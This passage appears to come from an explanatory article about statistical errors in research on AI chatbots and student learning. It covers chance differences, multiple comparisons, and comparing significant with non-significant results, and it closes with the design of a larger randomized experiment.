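
Strömberg and colleagues sorted students by their average score in a single month, so some in the top third probably had an unusually good month. Comparing AI users with other students in the same third should remove most of this effect. The scores also contained little noise. Among ninth-graders in the same class with similar backgrounds, a student who was 10 points ahead in September 2022 was still about 9 points ahead on the entrance exam in June 2025, after adjusting for AI use. An average over seven or more subjects is much steadier than a score on five multiple-choice questions.

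### Many comparisons

Researchers who compare enough groups will find some differences by chance. Contractor and Reyes looked at six characteristics other than academic ability, including gender, race and field of study, and four outcomes for each, which makes 24 comparisons. If AI had the same effect on everyone, we would still expect about two of the 24 to have a p-value below 0.10. The difference between women and men on the immediate test (p = 0.079), which the researchers call only suggestive, is therefore no surprise.

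Dividing students into quarters has the same effect, because readers notice the largest and smallest results. If AI helped every quarter equally, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.5 SD between the highest and lowest of four independent estimates, each with a standard error of 0.25. The observed differences were smaller, at 0.34 SD by SAT score and 0.24 SD by grades. The lowest quarter gained least on both measures, but many of the same students are probably in both lowest quarters, so the second result adds little to the first.

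Lehmann and colleagues tested three interactions with prior knowledge, on the overall score, understanding and the number of exercises solved. The Bonferroni correction, which is simple but strict, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and would raise the p-value for the overall score from 0.028 to 0.084. It is probably too strict here because the three outcomes overlap. The overlap also means that the significant results for the overall score and for understanding are not separate pieces of evidence.

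Counting the tests in a paper also leaves out the choices that researchers could have made differently, such as where to divide students by prior knowledge and whether to subtract pre-test scores. Researchers can limit this freedom by *pre-registering* a study, which means publishing the plan before they see the results. Lehmann and colleagues included the comparison by prior knowledge in their plans, but as an exploratory analysis.

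### A significant result beside a non-significant one

If an effect is significant in one group but not in another, that does not prove that the effect differs between them. Gelman and Stern (2006) illustrate this in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* with two effects, one of 25 and one of 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

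In the Taipei study, the p-values of 0.012 for beginners and 0.941 for experienced students imply standard errors of about 0.09 and 0.11. The difference of 0.21 SD between the two effects therefore has a standard error of about 0.14 and a p-value of about 0.13. Chung and colleagues tested the difference directly, adjusting for students' backgrounds, and found somewhat stronger evidence for it (p = 0.066), but still much weaker evidence than a reader might infer from comparing 0.012 with 0.941.

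The error also affects how people read the Middlebury results from the test a week later. Augmentation users scored 0.29 SD above the control group (p = 0.061), and automation users scored 0.19 SD above it (p = 0.330). The two groups of users differed by only 0.10 SD, which is well within the range of chance for groups of this size, so the results do not show that only the students who asked for explanations kept what they had learned.

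Sometimes the difference between two results does hold up. On China's high-school entrance exam, the top third of AI users lost 2.7 points more than the bottom third, with a standard error of 0.8. On the college entrance exam, the same difference was almost zero, with a standard error of 0.7. These estimates come from different students, so one can subtract them directly, which gives 2.7 points with a standard error of about 1.1 and a p-value of about 0.01. The gap does seem to differ between the two exams, although the reason could be the students' ages, the exams themselves or how closely teachers supervised the work.

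### A better experiment

An experiment that avoided these errors would start with a long pre-test in the subject itself, with questions easy enough for beginners and hard enough for the best students. The researchers would rank students by score, split the list into pairs of neighbours, and toss a coin to decide which student in each pair gets AI. The groups would then start with almost the same average and spread, which would prevent the imbalance seen in the Python experiments.

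The researchers would name one main result in advance, which is how much the effect of AI access on a later unaided test varies with students' exact pre-test scores. They would also check whether the effect changes in a straight line as pre-test scores rise, and publish each group's average score so that readers could compare gains in points and percentages. A trial run of the final test would show whether too many students get full marks or zero.

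The sample would have to be much larger than in most studies so far. Suppose the pre-test predicts the final test about as well as in the research that Simonsmeier and colleagues pooled, and scores follow a bell curve. A study would then need about 1,400 students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.2 SD change in the gap between the upper and lower halves, and about 5,800 for a 0.1 SD change. The Python experiments had 176 subjects in total, the Middlebury study had 211 and the main analysis in Taipei had 770. Assigning whole classes to AI would require even more students, because classmates resemble one another. Several universities could reach these numbers by running the same experiment and pooling their data.

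Such a trial could also test whether the way students use AI matters, without sorting them by what they chose to do. Researchers would randomly give some students a chatbot that allows copy and paste and others one that does not. Lehmann and colleagues made this comparison by accident, but between two separate experiments. Randomizing within a single trial would show whether easier copying changes what students learn, and whether the effect is larger for those who began with less knowledge.
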